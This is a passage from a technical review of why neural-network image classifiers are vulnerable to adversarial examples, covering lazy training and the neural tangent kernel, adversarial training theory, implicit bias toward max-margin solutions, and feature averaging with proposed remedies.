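The network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, Lip(f), is about 1.8 for 10 hidden layers and 2.4 for 100, up to a constant factor. The gradient at a typical input has length about 1 on the same scale, so the steepest place is only slightly steeper than an ordinary one. Dividing |f(x)| by Lip(f) gives a safe distance of order ‖x‖/√(d log(eL)), which nearly matches the length of a successful gradient step.

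With bias terms drawn from a fixed distribution such as a Gaussian, the lower bound stays the same, but the upper bound rises to order √L + √(log m). Dirksen and colleagues leave open which bound is closer to the true value.

De Palma and colleagues also extend their guarantee to an idealised form of learning. Suppose a random network generates the true labels, and Bayesian inference then picks a classifier at random from the random networks of the same kind that agree with the training labels. Averaged over the possible labels, this classifier has the same distribution as an untrained network, so the distance from an input to its decision boundary is distributed as it is for an untrained network. But random networks don't generate the labels of photographs, and gradient descent doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit those labels.

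## Are wide networks still fragile after training that barely moves their weights?

Training makes a network's weights depend on the data, and the theorems about random networks do not cover such weights. The simplest case to add is training that keeps every neuron very close to its random starting point. A sufficiently wide network can fit its training data this way, and many proofs that gradient descent succeeds on neural networks cover only this kind of training.

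### Learning with tiny movements

In the two-layer ReLU network with inputs of length 1, each random weight vector has a length of about √d. The m terms of f(x) have random signs and largely cancel, but training can shift them all in the same direction. If each weight vector moves by C₀/√m, for some constant C₀, each term changes by at most C₀/m, so the output can change by as much as C₀. With 100,000 neurons and 784 input dimensions, a movement of 1/√m is about 0.003, while each weight vector has a length of about 28.

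Movements this small switch few neurons on or off at a given input, so the output is almost a linear function of the weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + G(x)·Δ

Here f₀ is the network before training, Δ is the vector of weight changes, and G(x) is the vector of derivatives of f₀(x) with respect to the weights. The output is still a nonlinear function of x. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) defines lazy training as training in which a model behaves like this linear approximation. Lazy training depends on scale rather than on width as such. With a suitable scale factor, essentially any model with adjustable parameters can train lazily if its output starts close to zero.

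The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the dot product K(x, x′) = G(x)·G(x′). A small gradient step on the example x′ changes the output at x in proportion to K(x, x′). For a very wide ReLU network that trains only its hidden layer, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = x·x′ · (π − θ)/(2π)

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. A neuron contributes only if it is active for both, which happens with probability (π − θ)/(2π).

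With a squared loss and infinitely small steps, the output at any x changes at the rate

−(1/n) · Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

If K stays fixed, this equation has an exact solution. The training errors decay exponentially, and in the end the network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

with coefficients that make f(xᵢ) equal yᵢ for every training example. The random function f₀ is still there after training.

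The proof that the kernel K hardly changes looks circular, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, because it begins by assuming this. If K hardly changes, the errors shrink exponentially, so each neuron moves a total distance of at most a constant divided by √m. When m is large, such small movements can't change K much, which justifies the assumption. The network therefore learns no new features and only combines those that its random weights provided (a later section covers which of these are fragile).

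### One step flips every nearby network

Wang and colleagues proved that random networks remain fragile after lazy training. For a fixed input x of length 1, with probability at least 1 − γ over the initial weights, a single step of length of order 1/√d along the input gradient flips the sign of f(x) for every network whose neurons all lie within C₀/√m of their starting points.

The statement covers all these networks at once, so the final weights may depend on the data in any way, even on x itself. It holds for any loss and training algorithm, including adversarial training, as long as the neurons stay within the limit. Multiplying all the hidden weights by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction, so the theorem also covers rescaled copies of these networks, which may lie far from the starting point.

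As a corollary, for any distribution of inputs of length 1, with high probability over the initial weights, every network whose weights stay close to those initial values has a robust error of at least 90% for perturbations of size on the order of 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This follows because if the output changes sign between x and a nearby point, the network must be wrong at one of the two.

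The width must lie between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. At d = 784, d^2.4 is nearly nine million. If the constants were 1, no width would satisfy both limits until d reached about three million, so the evidence for images of ordinary size has to come from experiments.

C₀ must also stay fixed as d and m grow, which restricts the training set. If the n training inputs are perpendicular to one another, changing the output by about 1 at each input requires neurons to move by at least about √(2n/m), so C₀ has to grow like √n. If the classes instead differ along one shared direction, moving the neurons along it improves the output on all the examples, and C₀ need not depend on n. The theorem therefore applies to data that a network can learn with very little movement per neuron.

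### Counting the neurons that switch

The proof needs the same three estimates as for a random network: the output is of order 1, the input gradient is large, and the gradient hardly changes over the attacker's step. Training adds at most a constant C₀ to the output, so the first estimate still holds. If neurons could move much farther than 1/√m, the output could grow with the width, and a short step might no longer change its sign.

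For the gradient, Wang and colleagues count the neurons that training could switch on or off at x. A neuron whose weights move by at most C₀/√m can switch only if its input wⱼ·x was within C₀/√m of zero at the start. Since wⱼ·x is a standard normal variable, this has probability at most C₀/√m, so about C₀√m neurons could switch. The count depends only on the initial weights, so it holds for every nearby network at once.

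The initial gradient has a length of about √(d/2), or 20 when d = 784. With 100,000 neurons and C₀ = 1, only about 250 neurons can switch at x. These switches and the small movements of the other neurons can together change the gradient by at most about a sixth of its length.

The third estimate combines two kinds of switching because both the weights and the input now move. The grid argument of Bubeck and colleagues handles the initial weights, and a slightly larger count of neurons handles the effect of training at the perturbed input. The limits on width come from this step.

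### Telling zeros from ones

Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on MNIST 0s and 1s, shrinking the images to input dimensions d from 25 to 784. They trained networks with m neurons, for m from 1,000 to 100,000, and stopped if any neuron's weights had moved by more than C₀/√m, with C₀ between 10 and 40. All the networks had a test error below 1%. The shortest gradient step that changed a digit's predicted label, relative to the length of the image vector, fell roughly as 1/√d. A classifier could avoid this decline by averaging away the extra pixels, but lazy training doesn't find one that does.

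Networks were harder to fool when their neurons could move farther, most clearly in a second experiment with adversarial training. After every training step, the researchers pulled back any neuron that had moved more than a chosen distance V. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, robust accuracy dropped sharply to zero once the attacker's budget exceeded about 5/√d, or 18% of a digit's length at the full 784 pixels. When they fixed the budget at 20% and varied V, robust accuracy fell quickly to zero below about V = 25/√m. Just above that limit, training could produce networks that resisted the attack completely.

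A rough calculation gives numbers of the same order. If each neuron moves by C₀/√m along a fixed direction v of length 1, forwards or backwards according to its output sign, the network gains a linear term of about (C₀/2) v·x. The random function f₀ still contributes a gradient of length √(d/2). When the linear term determines the label, the distance to the boundary is therefore about

C₀ · |v·x| / √(2d)

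If v·x is about one half, this is 3.5/√d for C₀ = 10, and 0.32 for C₀ = 25 and d = 784. A lazy network can thus become robust when C₀ is comparable to √d, which is 28 here. The movement is still small, since with 1,000 neurons 25/√m is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's length. The theorem's condition for being "lazy" is therefore much stricter than requiring that the weights barely move.

### What the random start contributes

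In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) calculate exactly how much f₀ adds. Their networks learn a quadratic function xᵀBx from Gaussian inputs, with unlimited data and no noise. They measure fragility by the mean squared length of the network's input gradient, relative to that of the target function, so a value of 1 means the network is as steep as its target. The table gives their results for networks with at least as many neurons as inputs (many more for random features).

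| What training adjusts | Test error, relative to always predicting zero | Mean squared gradient, relative to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights, with no limit on movement | 0 | 1 |
| Output weights only (random features) | 1 − α² | α² |
| Hidden weights in the linear approximation, without f₀ | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden weights in the linear approximation, with f₀ | 0 | 1 plus the contribution of f₀ |

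The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the random weights match the structure of the target. The random-features model is flatter than the target only because it has not learned all of it, so its tradeoff between accuracy and robustness means little. The more important result is in the last row, where keeping the initial function f₀ makes the network steeper without making it more accurate. The resulting loss of robustness depends on how large f₀ is compared with the target.

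Initial scale is also central to *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which derives upper bounds on the average change in a network's output when its input is randomly perturbed. Under lazy training, the bound for a deep ReLU network first rises with width, then falls to a constant. The part that depends on the width m is proportional to √m · exp(−m/L³), where L is the number of layers. Taken at face value, this part peaks at m = L³/2, or 500 neurons for ten layers. In experiments on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and two to ten layers, the average change also rose and then fell.

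The effect of depth depended on the initialisation. Each ReLU layer halves the mean square of the signal. He initialisation doubles the variance of the weights to compensate, and deeper networks were more sensitive with it. LeCun initialisation doesn't compensate, so the bound on the change in output shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer. But the network's output before training shrinks by the same factor, so the distance to the decision boundary stays the same, and the smaller bound doesn't imply a more robust answer. Random perturbations are also far weaker than adversarial ones.

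Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks from much smaller initial weights, which takes training out of the lazy regime. On MNIST, these networks were considerably less sensitive to random perturbations than lazy ones, and their sensitivity decreased with width. Their theorem for this case covers only early training, when the output is still close to zero and so can hardly be sensitive to perturbations.

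A simple way to remove f₀ is to pair every neuron with a copy that has the same weight vector and the opposite output sign. The two cancel, so the network computes zero everywhere before training. Wang and colleagues' theorem requires independent signs, so it doesn't apply to this "mirrored" network. By the calculation above, lazy training can turn a mirrored network into nearly the linear function (C₀/2) v·x, which is robust whenever a linear classifier in the direction v is robust on the data.

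### Stopping early and training to the end

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that lazy training can be as robust as any method if it stops at the right time. They studied regression with a mirrored ReLU network. Inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and each label is the value of a true function f\* plus random noise. The adversarial risk is the average, over inputs x, of the largest squared difference between the network's output f(x′) and the true value f\*(x) that an attacker can cause by moving x to a point x′ at most r away.

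If s is the smoothness of f\* (roughly, the number of derivatives whose squares have a finite average), the smallest worst-case risk that any method can guarantee is of order

r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The first term is the error caused by the attack. It remains however much data there is, because f\* itself changes between x and x′. When s is at least 1, this term is of order r². The second term is the usual error from learning from n noisy examples.

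Ordinary training of a sufficiently wide network reaches this rate if s > d/2 and training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). The kernel's own functions have smoothness (d + 1)/2, and for a target with that smoothness the stopping time is a little more than √n. Stopping at this time keeps the learned function smooth, much as an explicit penalty on roughness would.

This no longer holds if training continues until the network fits every noisy label. Hou and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk then grows at least like log(n·rᵈ), provided n·rᵈ goes to infinity. Up to a constant, n·rᵈ is the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. The network reproduces their label noise exactly, so the attacker can move the input to the example with the largest error. The largest of N Gaussian errors is about √(2 log N) standard deviations, so the squared error grows like log N. The same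 bound holds at any training time after n^(1+6/d).

Good average accuracy does not protect against adversarial examples. Adding a narrow spike to the kernel gives a method that fits all the noise and still approaches f\* on average as n grows, because the resulting spikes in the fitted function take up almost no space. But an attacker can find these spikes, so the adversarial risk again diverges.

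In experiments with one and five input dimensions, and on a medical dataset with ten, the adversarial risk fell and then rose as training continued. The rise was drastic only in the one-dimensional experiment. The theorem needs dense data, which is hard to get in higher dimensions. With ten dimensions and r = 0.1, n·rᵈ stays below 1 until there are ten billion examples, so this argument can't explain why classifiers of photographs are fragile.

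The optimality result may be compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, who showed that every network near its starting point is fragile, however long it trains. Hou and colleagues hold d fixed while n grows, and the constants in their bounds may depend on d in any way. This makes 1/√d a constant too, and a risk of order r² at r = 1/√d may still be large enough for the sign to flip. They also compare the network with f\*, whose own value may be close to zero or change quickly near x, whereas Wang and colleagues ask only whether the sign changes. Finally, the mirrored network starts without the random function that makes the other networks fragile. How the risk behaves when d grows with n remains open.

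### Adversarial training close to the starting point

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved a limited guarantee for adversarial training in this regime. Suppose each neuron's weights can move by about R/√m, where m is the network's width. If the network is wide enough, then at some point during training its loss on adversarial versions of the training examples comes within ε of the lowest robust loss achievable with weight changes of that size. The result holds for deep ReLU networks and for two-layer networks with smooth activations, and the two-layer case requires a width of order R⁴/ε². The guarantee covers only the training examples and the attack used in training.

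This guarantee is useful only if the neighbourhood contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues assume that some function built from the kernel fits every training label under any perturbation the attacker can make, and they show that a wide network can then approximate that function. Wang and colleagues reply that their own theorem suggests the assumption may be wrong, since no robust classifier exists in the lazy regime.

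The assumption looks safe. Many kernels can approximate any continuous function, and a continuous function can fit all the labels robustly as long as the attacker's ranges around examples of different classes don't overlap. The theorem of Wang and colleagues rules out finding such a function with a fixed C₀ and independent output signs. In the theorem of Gao and colleagues, R depends on the data and can grow exponentially with the dimension. Gao and colleagues also use a mirrored two-layer network. Wang and colleagues list mirroring among the differences that may not matter, but it does matter, because a mirrored network can become a robust linear classifier with a constant C₀.

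Gao and colleagues also show that robust fitting needs a richer family of functions than ordinary fitting does. They measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points a family can label in every possible way. Some families of networks can fit any n well-separated examples with a VC dimension of order n log n. If the answer must also stay constant within a fixed distance of each example, the VC dimension must be at least of order nd.

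Adversarial training can also go on too long, and researchers call the resulting loss of robustness on new images robust overfitting. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, derived an exact formula for adversarial training of very wide networks with smooth activations and a squared loss. Under ordinary training, the errors on the training set after time t are exp(−Kt) times the initial errors, with K now the matrix of kernel values between training examples (leaving out the factor 1/n). Adversarial training replaces t by a separate clock for each example:

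Ξᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(gᵢ · ηᵢ(τ) · S) dτ

Here gᵢ is the squared length of the initial input gradient at example i, ηᵢ is the speed of the attack and S is its duration. Stronger attacks speed up training. If the perturbations are small enough, all the errors still shrink to zero, and the network ends up exactly where ordinary training would have taken it, losing any robustness it gained along the way. This is compatible with the result of Gao and colleagues, which concerns the best network reached during training, not the last one.

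The formula probably leaves out much of what real adversarial training does. In this model, the attack moves an example at a speed proportional to the network's error on it, so it stops moving examples that the network already fits. Attacks with a fixed budget don't weaken as the network's error shrinks. And if all inputs have the same length and face equally strong attacks, adversarial training of an infinitely wide network follows the same path as ordinary training, only faster.

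Fu and Wang turned the formula into a training method, Adv-NTK, which sets the clocks directly to reduce the loss on adversarial versions of held-out images. They tested it with 12,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives the robust accuracy of networks with five fully connected or five convolutional layers. Guessing would score 10% without an attack.

| Network | Budget per pixel | Ordinary training, infinite width | Adv-NTK, infinite width | Adversarial training, finite width |
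|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4/255 | 16.2% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
| Fully connected | 8/255 | 4.7% | 21.9% | 21.1% |
| Convolutional | 4/255 | 8.0% | 30.5% | 20.1% |
| Convolutional | 8/255 | 1.7% | 23.5% | 11.1% |

The infinitely wide networks in this table do not include f₀, because Fu and Wang average over all random starts. They are still fragile after ordinary training, so the random start can't be the only source of fragility on photographs. Adv-NTK uses the same kernel but raises robust accuracy considerably by fitting the examples to different degrees. At least part of the fragility therefore comes from how closely ordinary training fits the labels, since the same kernel can produce more robust functions.

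## Why does training choose a fragile network when a robust one exists?

Ordinary training may miss more robust functions because robust learning is harder. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially robust generalization requires more data* (2018) that a training set can be large enough for accurate classification but too small for robust classification. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues argued in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2019) that a robust classifier can exist but take too much computation to find.

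A shortage of data or computation may explain fragile networks trained on photographs, but training also produces fragile networks on simple tasks where robust learning is easy. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with d-dimensional inputs of length √d in tight, well-separated clusters. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is accurate on new inputs and withstands perturbations of order √d. A neural network trained on the same examples is just as accurate, but a much smaller perturbation changes its answer. Data and computation aren't scarce here, so the fragility must come from the implicit bias of training, which is its tendency to pick certain solutions among the many that fit the data.

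### What gradient descent maximises

The theory concerns two-layer ReLU networks with bias terms bⱼ and adjustable output weights vⱼ:

f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘ max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ)

Let θ be the list of all these parameters. Doubling θ multiplies every output by four and changes no prediction, so only the direction of θ matters for classification. A network is called homogeneous if multiplying θ by any positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c.

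The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which stays positive no matter how large y f(x) becomes. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling θ up always lowers the loss, so θ grows forever, and we need to determine which direction it settles into.

Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) answered this for training by gradient flow. If the loss becomes small enough, the direction of θ converges to a stationary point of the max-margin problem:

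minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

The margin is the smallest value of yᵢ f(xᵢ) over the training examples, with the length of θ held fixed. Finding the shortest θ that meets these constraints is the same as finding the direction with the largest margin.

The reason is that the loss gives each example a weight of about exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)) in the gradient. If the smallest yᵢ f(xᵢ) is 20 and another example has 30, the second pulls on the parameters with less than a twenty-thousandth of the weight. Late in training, nearly all the movement therefore comes from the examples with the smallest outputs. Since θ keeps growing while its direction settles, it must end up parallel to its own direction of movement:

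θ = λ₁y₁∇f(x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇f(xₙ)

Here the gradients are with respect to θ, every λᵢ is nonnegative, and λᵢ is zero unless yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and a θ that satisfies them along with the constraints is a KKT point. A KKT point need not be a global optimum, or even a local one.

For the hidden layer, the conditions imply that each weight vector is a combination of training inputs:

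wⱼ = vⱼ · (the sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ over the examples that activate neuron j)

The weight vector of a neuron with a positive output weight is thus a weighted sum of training examples, with positive examples added and negative examples subtracted. Unlike in lazy training, the sum doesn't include the neuron's random starting weights.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the theorem to some networks that are not exactly homogeneous, deriving approximate KKT conditions for them. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends it to Adam and Muon, two other popular training methods, and measures the length of θ by a general norm. A different norm can favour a different network, so results about gradient flow may not carry over to these methods.

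Convergence can also be extremely slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two neurons and two training points, −1 and +1, where the most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent converges to this boundary, so maximising the margin isn't always harmful. But for almost every starting point, the error shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. In more than 10% of successful runs from a standard random start, certain weights must grow to a total of about 100 before the boundary is within 0.01 of the best one. Since these weights grow like ln t, this would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. A theorem about the limit of training therefore needs support from experiments or an analysis of finite training.

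### A large margin is not a large distance

In a linear classifier, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, so the shortest w that gives every training example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1 also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. In a network, the length of the weight vector θ and the distance to the boundary depend on the weights in different ways, so the shortest θ that meets the same condition need not maximize that distance.

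Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training inputs, each of length √d and perpendicular to the others, with half in each class. One network gives each example its own neuron, with weights wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. A second network halves these weights and has no biases. Both output exactly +1 or −1 on every training example. The table adds a third network with one neuron per class, whose weight vector is the sum of that class's examples divided by d. The parameter lengths are calculated after rescaling the hidden and output weights to make the total length as small as possible. This rescaling does not change the function.

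| Network, for d = 3,072 | ‖θ‖² | Distance from a training example to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases | 6,148 | 27.7 (50% of the input's length) |
| One neuron per example, without biases | 111 | 1.4 (2.6%) |
| One neuron per class | 2.8 | 1.0 (1.8%) |

The most robust network's parameter vector θ has by far the largest norm. The network's biases keep all but one neuron switched off around each example, so an attacker can affect only that neuron until the perturbation is half as long as the input. These biases make the norm large, because each is 28 times the norm of its neuron's weight vector. Without biases, every other neuron sits exactly at its threshold, and an attacker can switch on all 1,536 neurons of the opposite class by moving the input slightly towards each of their examples.

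Sharing one neuron among many examples reduces the total size of the weights further. The length of a sum of perpendicular vectors of equal length grows only as the square root of their number, so one neuron can fit 1,536 examples with a weight vector about 39 times as long as it would need for one. But the neuron then also responds to small movements of the input along all 1,536 directions at once.

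### One perturbation for every training example

Vardi and colleagues turned this into a theorem about every KKT point. They first proved that a robust network exists under mild conditions. Suppose the inputs have length √d and the dot product of any two is at most cd in absolute value, for some c below 1. Then a network with one neuron per example fits all the labels, and changing its predicted label for any training example requires a perturbation longer than (1 − c)√d/4. For random inputs with c = 1/2, this bound is an eighth of the input's length.

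The negative result needs the examples to be more nearly perpendicular. Write s for the largest absolute dot product between two different inputs, and suppose that

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(s + 1))

and that each class has at least some fixed share of the examples. Then for every KKT point there is a vector

z = η(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ), with length of order √(d/n),

such that subtracting z from any positive example makes the output −1 or lower, and adding z to any negative example makes it 1 or higher. The size of z relative to the inputs is of order 1/√n.

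The proof first shows that all the examples lie exactly on the margin, so y f(x) = 1 for each. It then subtracts z from a positive example. In neurons with positive output weights, the input weights combine the vectors yᵢxᵢ with positive coefficients, so the neurons' inputs fall or stay the same. In neurons with negative output weights, the coefficients are negative, so the inputs rise. Some of these negative neurons may be off at the start, and raising their inputs then has no immediate effect. But the KKT conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be, so the first part of z is enough to bring them all to their thresholds. After that, every further rise lowers the output. The negative neurons must also have substantial weights, because otherwise the negative examples could not reach the margin. A short second part of z is therefore enough to lower the output by 2.

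The theorem holds for any width and any initial weights, provided training reaches a small loss. It also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which results about random weights do not explain. The direction z depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation works on every network that gradient flow could converge to, whatever its width or initial weights.

The condition limits n to about d/3 even when the inputs are exactly perpendicular. For d = 3,072, that is 1,024 examples, and z is then of order 1. Random inputs typically have dot products of around √d, and the largest among several pairs is greater, so for the same d the condition allows only about eight random examples. Vardi and colleagues extend the result to larger datasets in which only a few examples lie on the margin, but nobody knows in advance how many will lie there.

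Their experiments suggest that the effect persists well beyond this limit. They drew random inputs on the sphere with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, and trained networks with 1,000 neurons on between √d and d^1.5 examples. To get close to a KKT point, they kept raising the learning rate until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. In every setting, a single vector in the direction of z, much shorter than √d, flipped the network's prediction on every example whose margin was within 10% of the smallest. This covered all the examples in the datasets of size √d and at least 92% of those in the larger datasets. With d training examples, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly changed the length needed.

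Networks trained on random labels can only memorise their training examples, so they cannot be accurate on new inputs. They might well be fragile in ways that a useful classifier isn't.

### Networks that generalise and are still fragile

Frei and colleagues removed this objection by replacing single examples with clusters. Their data come from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 per coordinate, so the noise can be as long as the centre. All inputs in a cluster share a label.

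With at least k(ln d)² training examples, every KKT point provably classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. This number is close to the minimum, because no method can be expected to label a cluster it has never seen. The number of examples may also be far greater than d. Yet if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single vector of length of order √(d/k), added or subtracted according to the label, changes the network's classification of nearly all new inputs. A network with one neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

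The fragile direction is now the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, so it depends on the data distribution rather than on a particular training set. This fits the split-MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, where adversarial digits transferred between networks that had no training images in common.

The theorem again doesn't depend on width, so adding neurons doesn't help, even though a wide network can represent the robust solution. It also holds when neurons learn features of the data, which happens outside the lazy regime.

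The theorem requires unrealistic sizes, as do most of the theorems about random networks. If σ = 1, the input dimension d must exceed about 1.4 million for the theorem to cover even two perpendicular clusters. With d = 3,072 and much smaller noise, σ = 1/√d, it covers up to nine. The conditions also imply that a linear classifier can separate the two classes almost perfectly. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, including data that no linear classifier can separate.

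### Feature averaging

The KKT conditions show that these networks are fragile, but not what each neuron has learned. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) conjectured that, after training from very small weights, every important neuron points towards the average of its class's cluster centres. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this conjecture and named the phenomenon feature averaging.

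The fragility of such a network is easy to calculate without noise. Take k perpendicular centres μ₁, …, μₖ of length √d, with half in each class, and let

f(x) = max(0, w₊·x) − max(0, w₋·x)

where w₊ is the sum of the positive centres divided by d, and w₋ is the same for the negative centres. At a positive centre, w₊·x = 1 and w₋·x = 0, so the output is 1. The attacker subtracts 1/k of every positive centre and adds 1/k of every negative one. Each class has k/2 centres, so w₊·x falls by 1/2, w₋·x rises by 1/2, and the output is zero. The perturbation consists of k perpendicular pieces of length √d/k, so its total length is

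√k · √d/k = √(d/k)

No perturbation shorter than this reaches the boundary. For comparison, the network with one neuron per cluster and a bias of −1 withstands any perturbation shorter than √d/2. No classifier can raise this limit above √(d/2), because two cluster centres are √(2d) apart and the boundary must pass between them.

| d = 3,072, inputs of length 55.4 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
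| Sum of centres: distance to the boundary | 17.5 (32% of the input's length) | 5.5 (10%) |
| One neuron per cluster: guaranteed distance | 27.7 (50%) | 27.7 (50%) |
| Best possible distance | 39.2 (71%) | 39.2 (71%) |

The averaged direction predicts the label accurately, but each centre contributes so little to it that an attacker can reverse the prediction with a small perturbation. A later section covers such "non-robust features".

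Training finds this solution because of how neurons move while all the weights are still tiny. The network's output is then near zero, so every training example has about the same weight in the gradient. An example's effect on a ReLU neuron depends on whether it activates the neuron, but not on how strongly. A neuron with a positive output weight is therefore pulled about equally towards all the positive examples that activate it and pushed away from the negative ones that do. It turns towards the average of its class before it has grown large enough to affect the output, and afterwards it mostly grows in that direction.

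Li and colleagues analyse ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps, so their result doesn't depend on slow convergence to a KKT point. They fix the output weights and train the hidden layer from very small random weights. After enough steps, every hidden weight vector is close to the same multiple of the sum of its class's centres. The network then has nearly perfect accuracy on new inputs, but its robust accuracy against perturbations of order √(d/k) is nearly zero.

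The proof requires the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples n to be at least of order k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. If k = 10 and the constants are 1, that means ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. But the same pattern appeared in a simulation with k = 10, d = 3,072 and only 1,000 examples, where each neuron was about equally aligned with all five centres of its own class.

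### Changing the activation

If neurons average because they pull equally towards every active example, a different activation might break the tie. Min and Vidal proposed a polynomial ReLU, which replaces a neuron's output max(0, w·x) with

max(0, w·x)^q / ‖w‖^(q−1)

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output times the (q − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. Early in training, the pull of each example is now proportional to the same power of the cosine. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.2 with one centre and 0.1 with another. With q = 1, the ordinary ReLU, both pull equally. With q = 3, the closer centre pulls four times as hard, and its advantage grows as the neuron turns towards it.

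In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, ordinary ReLU neurons learned the two class averages, while neurons with q = 3 learned the individual cluster centres and the network became much more robust. Both the ReLU and polynomial networks are homogeneous, so the theory of margin maximisation applies to both. Implicit bias can therefore lead to a robust network or a fragile one, depending on the architecture.

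A year later, Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that for any q above 2 and clusters with little noise, gradient flow finds a robust classifier without training on adversarial examples. The classifier withstands perturbations of nearly the maximum possible length, which is 71% of a centre's length. The theorem assumes a squared loss and a small initialisation in which every centre already has a neuron clearly closer to it than to the other centres of its class. Random weights in high dimension don't satisfy this condition, because all their angles to the centres are close to 90°. In experiments, however, training from random weights still reached the robust solution.

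They also tried an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with tanh activations and logistic regression on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. None of these found a robust classifier, while the polynomial network with q = 3 came close to the best possible one. Evidently, adding depth alone is not enough, nor is switching to an arbitrary activation. Small initial weights also matter, because large ones leave random components in directions along which the data hardly vary (the subject of the next section).

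The evidence from real images is encouraging but limited. In their 2024 paper, Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks with 500 neurons to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Robust accuracy under an l-infinity attack rose with q, and accuracy on clean digits was also slightly higher. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits. The hidden layer's responses varied in more directions than with the ordinary ReLU, and Min and Vidal think this explains the improvement, but it is a looser mechanism than the one in the theory. They saw similar gains on photographs of objects from 256 classes, which they merged into ten groups. In that test, a large pre-trained network converted the photographs into features, and only the two-layer network on top used the new activation.

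### Giving the network finer labels

A second remedy changes the training labels instead of the activation. Li and colleagues train the network to predict which cluster each input belongs to. After training, they combine the cluster probabilities into a two-class answer. With these labels, gradient descent provably aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order √d.

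Finer labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues construct a network that labels every cluster correctly but is still fragile to perturbations of order √(d/k). Each of its neurons combines its own cluster's centre with the sum of all the centres in its class. The robust result therefore also depends on which accurate solution gradient descent finds, and with the finer labels it finds a robust one.

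To test this on images, they trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, from scratch to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, and CIFAR-10 images into the first five classes and the last five. For each dataset, they trained one network on only the two group labels and another on all ten class labels. They then added up the second network's ten scores within each group to get a two-class answer. Under l2 attacks of increasing size, the network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets.

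In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for averaging directly. They took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network and trained only the final layers. When they grouped the ten classes into two labels of five classes each, the neurons for each label were about equally aligned with the average features of all five of its classes. With ten labels, each group of neurons matched its own class. The theory predicts both results, but the earlier layers had already learned from CIFAR-10, which probably made the features much more clustered than the pixels are.

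Finer labels can't be a complete solution either, because DeepFool fooled CIFAR-10 networks with such short perturbations even though the networks had learned all ten classes. Supporters of feature averaging can reply that each class contains many finer features, such as dog breeds or backgrounds, and that the network averages those. Testing this would require labels for these features, which nobody has listed.

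### Do real data form perpendicular clusters?

MNIST bears some resemblance to the model. Min and Vidal subtracted the average training image and found that two images of the same digit usually have a large positive correlation, while images of different digits have a small or negative one. The subtraction matters because pixel brightness is never negative, so raw images all point in broadly similar directions. But Min and Vidal say that MNIST does not satisfy their assumptions.

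The number of clusters is a harder test. In the noiseless case, the relative perturbation is 1/√k, regardless of the input dimension. This formula can be used to calculate how many clusters would account for the perturbations that DeepFool found.

| Dataset | Average relative perturbation | Clusters needed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11% to 20% | 25 to 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% to 3.0% | 1,100 to 1,900 |
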